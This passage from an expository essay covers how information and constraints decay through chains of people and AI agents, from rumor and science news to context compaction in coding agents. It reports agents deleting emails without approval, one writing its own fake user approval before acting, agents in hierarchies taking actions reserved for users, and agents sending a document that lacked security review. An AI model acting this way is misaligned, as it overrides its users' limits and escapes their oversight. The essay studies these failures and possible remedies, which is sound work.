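The tone of the final sweetener texts was a poor guide to how certain the originals had been. Readers hadn't seen the originals, so they couldn't know what was missing. They thought the level of confidence was more appropriate in the later versions of both a cautious text (4.74 out of 7, up from 3.72) and an assertive one (4.41, up from 3.65).

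### Hedges in speech

Hedges also differ in formality. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, had a small language model summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", became much rarer. Formal ones, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but not enough to make up for the loss.

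The summaries lost words expressing certainty as well as hedges, so they did not simply sound more certain. This fits the idea that summarising removes emphasis along with doubt. Some of the lost hedges may have been verbal habits, since people often say "kind of" without being unsure. But replacing such hedges with formal phrases can make a hesitant speaker sound like a careful expert.

Wake and colleagues then asked another model to identify the misleading videos. It mistook one of the 64 misleading videos for a sound one when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries. With the summaries, it also recognised more of the ten sound videos (eight instead of four), so the summaries seem to have made all the videos look more trustworthy. The hedges may be only part of the reason, because the summaries also contained less emotional language and more technical and institutional terms.

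### From research papers to the news

People strengthen claims too. Science news is a natural transmission chain, from research paper to press release to news story. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) compared all three for health research in leading journals. They counted a statement as exaggerated only if it went further than the paper. Among press releases about studies that found only a correlation, 21% made a stronger causal claim than the paper, compared with 33% in the team's earlier study of university press releases.

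When a journal's press release overstated the causal claim, 80% of the news stories did too, compared with 26% when the press release didn't. Some of the overstatement therefore arose between the press release and the news story.

Some research papers overstate their findings before the media report on them. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites an analysis of the 50 health studies shared most online, in which 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles about them overstated the evidence for a causal link.

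Only about 15% of press releases included an explicit caveat, such as a warning that healthier people may simply have more vitamin D. When a release did include one, news stories often kept it. The odds that a news story would contain a caveat were more than nine times higher if the press release had one.

Sumner and colleagues found no evidence that caveats in press releases make journalists lose interest, although press officers may leave them out for that reason. Among press releases that gave explicit health advice, 48% of those with caveats led to news stories, compared with 56% of those without. But only 29 of these press releases had caveats, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of coverage. The researchers also didn't choose which press releases had caveats, and the journalists who covered the ones that did may have been more careful anyway.

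## How well instructions survive passage down management layers

Perhaps the best-known statistic about communication in companies, that only 20% of what a board of directors says reaches the workers, has a weak source. The few studies that measured how real messages travel through organisations don't support it. An 80% loss would be heavier than in Allport and Postman's rumor experiments, where about 30% of the details survived.

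### Where the 20% figure comes from

Management writers usually credit the figure to the communication researcher Ralph Nichols and a survey of 100 companies. In *Barriers To Communication*, a 1965 talk to company training directors, Nichols attributed the survey to Savage-Lewis, an advertising communications firm in Minneapolis. He said that 67% of a message from the chairman of the board reaches a vice-president, 56% reaches a general supervisor, 40% a plant manager, 30% a foreman and 20% the workers. He added that two people at the same level, such as two foremen, sometimes get 90% of a message across to each other.

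Nichols didn't explain how the firm chose the messages, whom it questioned, or what counted as getting through. The 20% could be the share of a message that workers remembered, the share of workers who heard it, or a guess by managers. As a communications firm, it also had an interest in finding that companies communicate badly.

The figures look suspiciously regular. If every handoff preserved 72.5% of what was left, the five results would be 72%, 53%, 38%, 28% and 20%, which is close to what Nichols reported. Chain experiments more often show a large loss at the start and then a plateau. The figures look more like a rule of thumb than a set of measurements, though their regularity doesn't prove that anyone made them up.

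Nichols blamed the losses on tension between people of different status, but he was comparing one conversation between equals with a message passed through five conversations. Even if each conversation preserved 90% of the message, only 59% would remain after five, so about half of the total loss could occur without any difference in status. In the same talk, he repeated the claim that nobody makes effective use of more than 5% of their higher mental faculties. He wasn't very critical of striking numbers, so the 20% figure deserves very little weight.

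### Four messages from a mayor

Researchers have rarely followed real messages through several levels of an organisation. McPhee's *Vertical Communication Chains* (1988) reviewed five bodies of related research and argued that such chains needed more study. A master's thesis from Montana provides an example of direct measurement.

Connors (1970), in *A Comparative study of communication efficiency*, tracked four real messages from the mayor of Missoula to his staff. On four mornings, the mayor's message went by telephone to the fire and street departments, followed by a typed memo. Later in the day, employees reported on a questionnaire whether they had heard the message, when, and from whom. They also answered five multiple-choice questions about the who, what, where, when and why of the message.

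| Message | Fire department: heard it | Fire department: average score out of 5 | Street department: heard it | Street department: average score out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive driving classes | 13 of 13 | 4.7 | 11 of 18 | 3.4 |
| City telephones | 13 of 13 | 4.7 | 9 of 13 | 4.2 |
| Tax exemption | 11 of 13 | 3.9 | 5 of 17 | 3.2 |
| Traffic laws | 5 of 11 | 3.4 | 11 of 16 | 4.0 |

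The scores include only people who had heard the message. Over all four messages and both departments, 68% of employees had heard the message, and they got 81% of the questions right. Counting the rest as knowing nothing would give a misleading figure of 56% for the share of content that arrived, because about 70% of the shortfall came from people who hadn't heard the message.

Who heard a message depended a lot on luck. On the morning of the traffic message, a fire alarm at about eight o'clock sent everyone at headquarters except the secretary out to fight the fire. She took the message and gave it to the chief an hour and a half later, and most of the firefighters never heard it. Rain that morning kept many of the street workers in the garage, near the noticeboard with the memo on it. As a result, the street department, which usually did worse, did better that day.

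Resentment probably wasn't the main problem, although Connors suggests that the street workers, who drove for a living, rejected the message about driving classes because they took it as a criticism. Three of the eight he interviewed did say they had paid little attention to it. But the message about tax exemption, which criticised nobody, took just as long to arrive and reached a much smaller share of the department.

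The conditions favoured accuracy. The messages were short, they passed through only a few levels, and Connors tested people the same day with questions they could sometimes answer by guessing. The memo on the noticeboard also let everyone read the original. A complicated instruction that managers explained only in meetings would probably be passed on less accurately. Connors never recorded how anyone reworded the messages, so the study can show that a street worker got the date wrong but not which of his colleagues had changed it.

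### The company grapevine

Connors adapted his questionnaire from Keith Davis, a management professor who traced informal news through a company in 1953. Davis asked each person when, where, how and from whom they had heard a piece of information, then reconstructed its route. In one case, 81% of the managers knew that an executive planned to resign, but only 11% had passed the news on. When a few people each tell many others, news can reach a whole company in far fewer handoffs than if each person told only one other.

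Davis's later work is the source of another popular statistic, on the accuracy of the grapevine. Oklahoma State University's *Informal Communication Networks* gives a range of 75% to 95%, and Time reported his finding that "well over three-fourths" of company rumors are accurate. These figures measure how much of what people pass on is true, and don't count what they leave out or the people who hear nothing. Comparing them with the 20% figure therefore doesn't show that gossip works better than management.

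The grapevine makes it hard to treat a company as a single chain. In a survey at a US naval test station, which Connors describes, 38% of employees expected to hear of an important change first through the grapevine, while 27% named their supervisor and 17% an official memo. The question was hypothetical, but if they were right, most employees already know something about a new instruction when their manager explains it, and they have to weigh the manager's version against what they heard earlier.

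### Managers who can't list the priorities

More recent research has mostly asked managers what they know, without tracking a particular message down the hierarchy. London Business School's *Two thirds of senior managers can't name their firms' top priorities* describes a survey of 11,000 executives and managers at more than 400 companies, including people who had taken one of the school's strategy courses. Only a third could list their company's top three priorities. Even with up to five answers each, only about half of the respondents at a typical company named the same priority.

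MIT Sloan Management Review's *No One Knows Your Strategy* reports an even lower share. At 124 organisations, 28% of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could list three priorities. The article, by Donald Sull, Charles Sull and James Yoder, also describes a large technology company where 97% of senior leaders said they clearly understood the priorities. When the researchers asked managers there to write down the company's five priorities, which hadn't changed for two years, a quarter could list three and a third couldn't list any.

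The layers between the chief executive and the middle managers do not fully explain these results. Fortune (2015) reports that in the larger survey, only about half of the senior managers who had helped set the objectives could identify them. An article in Chief Executive describes a chief executive who discussed her five priorities at every management meeting. Fewer than a third of her direct reports could name even two, although they had heard the priorities from her.

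Much of the problem therefore exists before the first handoff. Some companies may not have a clear set of priorities to pass on, and others may have a list so vague that nobody needs it to do their job. The surveys also ask people to produce the list from memory, which is much harder than answering Connors's multiple-choice questions. A sales manager who can't recite the company's priorities may still know what her own boss wants this month. These surveys didn't measure that knowledge, which matters more for a specific instruction.

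### How losses could multiply

The idea that each layer of management loses part of an instruction also appears in economics. In the 1960s, Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs argued that officials interpret orders in light of their own goals before giving orders to the people below them, so a little of the top official's purpose is lost at each level. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this idea to explain why companies don't grow forever. He cited Bartlett's serial reproduction experiments, including a series in which a drawing of an owl turned into a cat, as evidence that small losses build up.

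In Williamson's model, a is the share of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's aims, and it is the same at every level. In a company with n layers, the share of the bottom layer's work that serves the aims of the person at the top is

a^(n − 1)

This is the constant-loss formula applied to work instead of details. Suppose a is 0.9 and a company has four layers, with one director, 5 department heads, 25 supervisors and 125 workers. Instructions are handed down three times, so 0.9³, or about 73%, of the workers' effort goes toward what the director wanted. The 125 workers accomplish as much for the director as about 91 perfectly directed workers would.

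If the company adds a fifth layer, again with five people under each manager, it will have 625 workers, but only 66% of their effort will serve the director's aims, so they will do the work of 410. The company gets more done in total, but the useful work per employee, managers included, falls from 0.58 to 0.53 of a worker. With enough layers, that work will no longer cover the wages. If a were 1, useful work per employee would stay at about 0.8 however many layers the company added, and nothing in the model would limit the company's size.

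The 0.9 is only an illustration, and the real value would be very hard to measure. The multiplication also assumes that each layer loses a further tenth of whatever reaches it. Suppose instead that everyone in the company objects to the same tenth of an instruction, such as a tedious safety check. Once the department heads drop it, the supervisors and workers have nothing left that they want to drop, so 90% of the instruction survives rather than 73%.

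The model also leaves out several ways that real companies limit the damage. If orders are written down, workers who can read the original will know about a constraint that their supervisor forgot to mention, although they may still ignore it. If the director compares the finished work with the original plan and gets half of the discrepancies corrected, the share rises from 73% to 86%. If the director skips the layers and speaks to the workers in person, there is only one handoff, and the model gives 90%. The mayor's memo in Missoula reached people in a similar way, since anyone who walked past the noticeboard could read it.

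The model is also a poor guide to what a particular instruction will lose. If a supervisor changes the plan because they know a machine is broken, the change counts as a loss unless the director would have approved. A team that ignores the instruction's only constraint can still score very well, because effort counts toward the score.

### Not hearing, misunderstanding and filtering

A share like Williamson's a, or a survey result like the 28%, combines at least three problems. Some people never hear the instruction, some misunderstand it, and some understand it but leave part of it out when they pass it on. The workers at the end may do the same wrong thing in each case, but a manager who wants to prevent it needs to know which problem occurred. For example, repeating an announcement is a good way to reach people who missed it, but it will do little about a supervisor who prefers not to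 mention part of it.

In Missoula, not hearing was clearly the largest of the three. Connors's data can't separate the other two, because a wrong answer from a street worker could reflect his own mistake or something a colleague had left out. His interviews give some hints. All 16 interviewees thought that messages change as they pass from person to person, and nine said that the usual change was an omission. One said that if a message made no sense, he would use his own judgement about what the sender meant, which is how a well-meaning person can introduce a prior into a chain.

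Half of the interviewees said that if the next person would dislike a message, they would do something about it before passing it on. Some of them meant they would discuss it with the sender, which could make the message more accurate. Another said he would look for a way to deliver it without giving too much offence.

A 1970 laboratory experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gives much clearer evidence of filtering. Each participant learned that someone who was out of the room needed to call home for either good or bad news. When that person came in, 35 of the 36 participants said there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, compared with 26% when it was bad.

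The participants had only just heard the message, so forgetting can't easily explain such a large gap. Nearly all of them passed on the message itself and left out the unpleasant part. A manager could do the same by telling a team to work on Saturday without mentioning that the client is threatening to leave. The team would receive the instruction intact but wouldn't know how much depended on it.

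Subordinates also filter what they report upward, which can keep the people at the top from finding out that an instruction has gone wrong. In his talk, Nichols described employees' habit of telling their superiors that everything is fine, but he supported it mainly with jokes and a Bible story. Connors cites better evidence from a 1962 study by William Read. It found that subordinates who badly wanted promotion were less accurate when they reported potentially threatening information to their bosses, even if they trusted those bosses. Fulk and Mani point out that when subordinates alter what they report, managers may issue the wrong orders, or none at all. A director can't use such reports to correct the losses in Williamson's model, because the managers who dropped part of the instruction also report on whether people followed it.

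## How constraints are lost when AI agents summarize and hand over tasks

An AI agent can lose part of an instruction without passing the task to anyone else. Each time the agent decides what to do next, its software sends the language model the whole conversation so far, including the files it has read and the commands it has run. On a long job, this text grows too long for the model, so the software has to compact it.

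### Compaction and handoff notes

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how most popular coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, deal with this:

1. The user's request, the model's replies and the results of its actions build up in a history.
2. When the history approaches a set length, the software sends it to a language model and asks for a summary.
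3. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there.
4. When the history fills up again, the model summarizes a history that already contains the earlier summary.

The same model often writes every summary in this chain. The software usually stores the full conversation, but the agent no longer works from it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) again for each query could cost $13 and take 26 minutes.

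Compaction replaces an agent's earlier conversation with a summary but leaves files unchanged. Suppose a user asks an agent to build a booking page without changing the payment code. After compaction, the agent can work out what the half-finished page is for by opening it, but nothing in the files shows that the payment code is off limits. If that instruction exists only in the conversation and the summary omits it, the agent can't recover it.

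Instructions are much less likely to be lost when they are in the system prompt, a block of text that the software sends with every call to the model. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to do what the rules forbade. Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, raised the rate of violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, but didn't change the rate when the rule was in the system prompt.

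Agents also lose instructions when they delegate. In the system that *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes, a coordinating agent writes a brief for a sub-agent that does the coding. The sub-agent can open shared files, but otherwise it knows only what is in the brief. The coordinator's information about the sub-agent's work can be similarly limited. In an experiment in *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), the coordinator saw only the sub-agent's written report, not its actions. A coordinator in that position might never learn that the sub-agent had broken a rule.

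### The inbox experiment

In February 2026, an AI alignment director at Meta reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her emails, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment around this incident (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026). They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, but to wait for the user's approval before acting. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

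The inbox was long enough to trigger compaction before the agent finished reading it. A script then sent the agent messages such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. When the researchers repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, it deleted emails in 13 sessions.

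The researchers continued each of 20 summaries in five ways to produce the 100 sessions, so the effective sample is smaller than 100. Still, the loss of the constraint seems to explain most of the deletions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the constraint (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

One summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. Such a change may explain why repeating the constraint helped only partly, since the agent was then told to wait while its summary described deletion as its job. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

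### How many constraints survive

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints, such as showing the user an email before sending it, using metric units, or replying only in bullet points. They added one constraint at a time to the start of long histories from chats, tool-using agents and research agents. Another model judged whether the constraint was still present after compaction.

On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. This figure covers eight set-ups, two of which didn't use a language model to write summaries and kept almost nothing. The average for the other six was about 23%, with a very wide range:

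| Model writing the summary | Summary prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 30B | General | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | General | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | With a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | With a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

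GPT-5.4 mini did best even though its histories were more than twice as long as the others. A section for constraints usually helped, but not for the chat histories. These were rather artificial, because each 100,000-token version joined about 128 separate conversations. It might have been reasonable to treat a request from the first conversation as expired, although the request specified "for the rest of this session". Joining conversations can't explain all of the losses, because the 100,000-token research histories came from single runs and their summaries still kept less than 20% of the constraints.

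Constraints survived more often in short histories and when they came near the end. In one set-up, 36% of constraints placed at the start of a history survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Calling a constraint important sometimes helped, raising survival from 9% to 22% in one case but only from 36% to 37% in another.

Storing the constraints separately was much more effective. A small model read each user message and added any lasting constraint to a list, which the software attached to the summary. Between 90% and 95% of the constraints survived. gpt-oss-120b then chose between a response that followed the constraint and one that broke it. It chose correctly at least 93% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% with the summaries alone, which is close to guessing.

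Compaction caused only some of the errors in this test. When the model had the full history, including the constraint, it still chose correctly only 59% to 71% of the time. A constraint can evidently lose much of its influence in a long conversation even without summarization.

### The goal survives and the limits do not

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. A language model listed 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% of them.

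This is far above Wang and colleagues' 17%, but the two teams counted different things. Feature requirements, which describe what to build, were Salle and colleagues' largest category, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of them. The summaries lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which put something off limits. These last two percentages are imprecise because the counts were small. There were only 39 process instructions, for example. A second model judged the losses to be somewhat higher overall but found the same gap between feature requirements and the two kinds of limits.

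Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task. An agent can't do much without a description of what to build, but it can easily continue without being told what to leave alone. A summary that omits such a constraint also reads as complete, just as a claim does without its hedge.

Repetition probably also helps the goal survive. An agent building a booking page will mention the page repeatedly as it works, but if it obeys an instruction to leave the payment code alone, it may never mention that code. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this in 126 constraints from real software projects. Keeping the last five turns of the conversation preserved 17.5% of them, apparently because agents sometimes restated a constraint while they worked. The same method preserved almost none of the constraints that the researchers had inserted.

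A different team, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern in notes between agents. In *Facts Without Rules*, they had models summarize conversations that contained both practical facts and limits on sharing information, such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well each kind of content survived on a scale from 0 to 1. The limits scored about 0.80 in open-ended summaries and 0.57 when the model had only 25 words, while the facts stayed close to 1. An agent that receives a fact without its limit has no reason to keep the fact private.

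### Good scores with missing rules

Salle and colleagues also tested agents on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Each summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Across all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

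The GPT models generally compacted more often than Claude, so they probably wrote a larger share of the later summaries. Some of the increase from one missing rule to two may therefore be due to which models were still in the sample. The losses also slowed down, with about one rule left by the tenth summary. Almost nothing would have been left if every summary had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first.

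The agents' scores barely showed this. On ProgramBench and a second benchmark, scores (from 0 to 1) stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many times an agent had compacted its history. When the researchers gave a zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as compactions accumulated, to 0.28 below average for runs with at least 32 compactions. But those runs were also longer, which gave the agents more opportunities to break a rule.

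### Whether a missing rule leads to a violation

A more direct test found little evidence that the missing rules caused violations. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had omitted it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 29% of the omitted constraints that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the Claude runs that broke a rule had done so before the first compaction, so a bad summary can't have caused those violations.

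Chen found a much stronger effect. Across five models, agents broke 38% of the rules that the summary had dropped and none that it had kept. In a further test with GLM-5.1, removing the rule from a summary led to violations 60% of the time, and putting the rule back stopped the violations.

The difference between the two studies makes sense, because Chen's agents were asked directly to do the forbidden thing soon after compaction. A ProgramBench agent that has forgotten the internet ban may still have no reason to go online.

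The effect of losing a rule also depends on what the agent would do without it. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety rules that models often follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Losing a constraint is most dangerous when the agent wouldn't have followed it by default, which is often why the user had to state it.

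In Chen's experiment, the model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. Testing only whether an agent obeys the rules it can see would not have revealed this difference.

### Mentioned but no longer in force

A constraint can also stop affecting what agents do while it is still in the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this a loss of "operational force". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a document that a company must not send to a vendor without a security review. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff note mentions this but calls the approval a formality that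 shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

To find the problem, someone would have to ask whether the agent may send the document now. Searching for the word "approval" would not reveal it, because the word is in the note. Asking a reader whether the approval was missing would not reveal it either, because the reader would answer correctly.

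Sun and colleagues tested whether constraints survive handoffs in invented office tasks. A model first identified the obstacle correctly, and a model then wrote a handoff note. A separate model call chose an action after seeing the note but not the full policy. When the note stated the constraint directly, the constraint always survived and the agent never took the forbidden action. When the note was produced by *multihop compression*, or repeated summarizing, the constraint lost its force in 97.2% of cases and the agent chose the forbidden action in 31.9%.

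The 97.2% is a poor estimate of how often this subtler loss happens, because it includes notes that left out important parts of the constraint. 74% of the notes had lost or weakened the condition itself, such as the need for approval. One model also simulated the successive summaries by writing every stage in a single response.

The experiment also can't show that adding handoffs weakened the constraint. In a related comparison, a light summary with one handoff weakened it 25% of the time, and an ordinary summary with two handoffs weakened it every time. But the researchers changed the format and framing of the notes along with the number of handoffs. The versions with three and four handoffs also suggested that everyone had agreed to deliver the work.

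The repair experiments are more informative because they show which part of the constraint made the agent stop. Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and restored the full constraint: the instruction to stop, the condition that had to be met, who could approve the action, and what to do in the meantime. The share of agents that recognized the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and the share choosing the forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero.

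Another test restored one part of the note at a time. Adding only the missing condition reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop eliminated them. Telling an agent that approval is missing may therefore do little unless the note also makes clear that the agent has to wait.

However, these agents had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. A more cautious agent might have stopped on reading that approval was missing. When the researchers told agents to check for visible authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The notes were unchanged, so they could still mislead a later agent that didn't make the same check.

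### More layers of agents

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested real hierarchies of agents on 600 office tasks. Each task allowed some actions and reserved others for the user's approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter and also have a tool that could fax it. Nobody tried to trick the agents into breaking the rules.

A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate rose to 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The extra levels increased the task completion rate by only 4.6 percentage points.

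This resembles Williamson's model of management layers, but the deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so the number of levels may not fully explain the result. Networks of agents without a supervisor took reserved actions in less than 1% of tasks, even with eight agents, but they finished 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for the hierarchies.

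## What keeps a chain accurate

If a summary drops a constraint, the reader can recover it only from somewhere else, by asking the writer, hearing from a second source, checking the facts directly, or rereading the original instruction. Researchers have tested all four remedies, the first three mainly with people and the last mainly with language models.

### Conversation between links

The rumor chains that DiFonzo describes were more accurate when each teller and listener could discuss the message. Tan and Fay (2011), in *Cultural transmission in the laboratory*, compared chains that passed on a narrative text, some in which neighbours could talk freely and others in which they couldn't interact. Both kinds lost details, but people in the interactive chains recalled the text more accurately. Most listeners asked for clarification and gave the narrator feedback, and narrators with more engaged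 listeners recalled more accurately. The listeners may not have caused that improvement, because someone who remembers a story well is probably also easier to engage with.

Questions can restore only what the previous person still knows, so they can slow the loss but not reverse it. In the constant-loss model, raising the share of the message that survives each handoff from 80% to 90% still leaves only 12% after 20 handoffs.

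Listeners also have to notice that something is missing, which is hard when the message still seems complete. Conversation takes up two people's time at every handoff, and it can't help someone who inherits a note from a colleague who has left.

### Two sources instead of one

Most of the chains described so far had one person at each link. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) argued in *One cultural parent makes no culture* that traditions are much harder to maintain when each person learns from only one other person.

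Eriksson and Coultas (2012), in *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories*, tested whether chains keep more of a story when each person receives it from two people instead of one. In the one-source chains, each person received the story twice from the same person and passed it on twice to one other. In the two-source chains, each person received one version from each of two people and passed the story on to two people. The two-source chains kept more of the story, both in writing and in speech. Extra repetition can't explain the difference, because everyone received the story twice.

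A detail is more likely to survive when each person hears it from two people than when they hear it twice from one. Suppose each telling has a 70% chance of getting a particular detail across. Someone who hears two tellings from a person who knows the detail has a 91% chance of learning it, because they miss it only if both tellings fail. If each link is one person who hears two tellings from the person before, the detail has a 39% chance of lasting ten links. If each link is two people who each hear one telling from both of the people before them, a person at the tenth link has a 69% chance of knowing the detail, because when one person loses it, the next two can still get it from the other.

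The calculation assumes that each telling succeeds or fails independently. Eriksson and Coultas found that this wasn't quite true, since a person's first telling tended to be more accurate than their second. A more serious problem arises when two sources lose the same things. Two of Bartlett's students might both have dropped the ghosts because neither could make sense of them, and two supervisors who heard an instruction from the same department head will both be missing whatever the department head left out. A second source therefore protects better against random forgetting than against a shared prior. It also gives people conflicting versions to choose between, which can be a problem if they have to act quickly.

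### Fresh evidence

The convergence theorem assumes that each person learns about a subject only from the previous person in the chain. If each person also sees some evidence for themselves, the chain no longer has to end at the prior, but it won't necessarily improve.

Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied chains of people learning how one quantity depends on another. In one condition, each person saw real examples mixed with examples that the previous person had produced, and couldn't tell which were which. People at the end of these chains did no better than someone who had seen only the real examples. The real examples kept the chain from drifting away from the true relationship, but nobody benefited from what earlier people had learned.

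The chains did learn the correct relationship when people passed on how plausible they found the different possibilities. A Bayesian learner who uses the previous person's whole posterior as a prior benefits from all the evidence behind it. If ten people each see five examples, the tenth person's beliefs reflect all 50. Someone who receives only a few examples based on the previous person's best guess can't tell whether that guess rested on 45 observations or none. A hedge such as "probably" conveys some of this missing information by giving the next person a rough idea of how much contrary evidence should change their mind.

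Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objected to the claim that knowledge can accumulate only if people communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. If that were true, she argued, we could not explain how people acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs. She also pointed out that iterated learning, the method Beppu and Griffiths used, had already produced accumulation without such communication. For example, the alien languages became more structured although no student ever explained a rule to the next. But a language can improve just by becoming easier to learn. The chains in Beppu and Griffiths' experiment faced a harder test because they had to get closer to a fact about the world.

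People usually pass on more than bare examples but less than everything they believe. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) studied this kind of transmission in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, with 927 people in 45 chains. Each person decided which of eight blocks were "blickets". They saw how the previous person had sorted all eight, then watched the researchers test two, four or six of them on a machine that lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for any other block.

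When people saw only two tests each, the next few people in the chain made fewer errors than the first, but later people did not improve further. When people saw six, they hardly needed the previous person's answers. The hardest rule depended on a block's shape, colour and stripe together. With two tests each, people learning this rule did no better than chance on the blocks they hadn't seen tested, although the 30 people in each chain saw 60 tests between them. A chain of Bayesian learners who passed on their full beliefs would eventually have got every block right.

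Gathering evidence at every link can take a lot of work, and these results suggest that much of that work is wasted if people pass on only their conclusions. For example, a team leader might tell her successor to use the second supplier. If she adds that she has tried the first supplier only once, her successor knows that another trial might be worthwhile.

### Players who leave advice

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) combined fresh evidence with written advice in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. Ten chains of eight people each played ten unfamiliar video games. Players had two lives in each game and then left a message for the next player, who started again from the first level. The message box already contained the text they had inherited, which they could add to, edit or delete. They earned a bonus if the next player did well.

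The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the total rose by about 1.5 levels with each new player. A separate group played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average individual and used about the same number of lives. The chains were probably at a slight disadvantage, because each new player had to replay the early levels, while individuals could continue from the level they had reached.

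Tessler and colleagues also found that the two groups' learning curves, measured by the area under each game's curve, correlated at 0.87. The same games were hard for both groups, but the correlation does not show that the groups learned equally fast.

The advice stayed useful even after passing through some very weak players. In some chains, one player beat a whole game, the next failed the first level, and the one after that beat the whole game again. Players who did badly tended to make fewer changes, so they passed on most of what they had received. About 80% of edits were additions, and the typical message grew from two sentences to six. If players had needed to rewrite the advice from memory, as Bartlett's participants did with their stories, a single weak player could have done much more damage.

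The experiment can't separate the effects of the editable message, the bonus and the games themselves. The games may have mattered most, because a player who followed bad advice soon found out. Many constraints aren't tested this way. Someone who forgets that they mustn't contact a client may notice nothing wrong until the client complains.

*Language and Experience* (2025) used a similar design with ten generations of computer agents, which also had two lives each. The agents improved in every game they hadn't mastered from the start. Progress was less steady when a game had two workable strategies and the message described only one, because later agents sometimes failed to explore the other.

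### Seeing the original again

People can use evidence about the world to check whether advice works, but they usually need the original instruction to know what a manager or client wanted. The Gaussian model of remembered fish widths can illustrate how much access to the original might help.

In a closed chain, someone who sees a width x reproduces kx + (1 − k)m on average, where m is the width they expect and k is the weight they give to what they saw. Now let everyone see the seed, x₀, as well as the latest version, x. They give the seed a weight of w and the latest version a weight of 1 − w. On average, they then produce

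k[w·x₀ + (1 − w)x] + (1 − k)m

The chain settles when this equals x, which happens at

[kw·x₀ + (1 − k)m] / [1 − k(1 − w)]

In the long run, the chain therefore keeps a share kw / [1 − k(1 − w)] of the seed's distance from the prior. With k = 0.8 and w = 0.5, this is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If people expect fish to be 4 cm wide and the seed is 7 cm, the average settles at 6 cm and is already close to that by the third link. A closed chain would eventually fall to 4 cm.

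Even a little attention to the original prevents a complete loss. With w = 0.1, the chain keeps 29% of the distance however long it gets. But access to the original can't remove all the drift. With w = 1, everyone works only from the original, and each person still keeps just 80% of the distance, as the first person in a closed chain does.

This is only an illustration, since people can't average task instructions the way they can average widths. The formula also assumes that the latest version doesn't change how people read the original. That assumption may have failed in the nuclear-power chains, where rereading the source documents made messages more accurate but not significantly less negative.

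### Where source access helps

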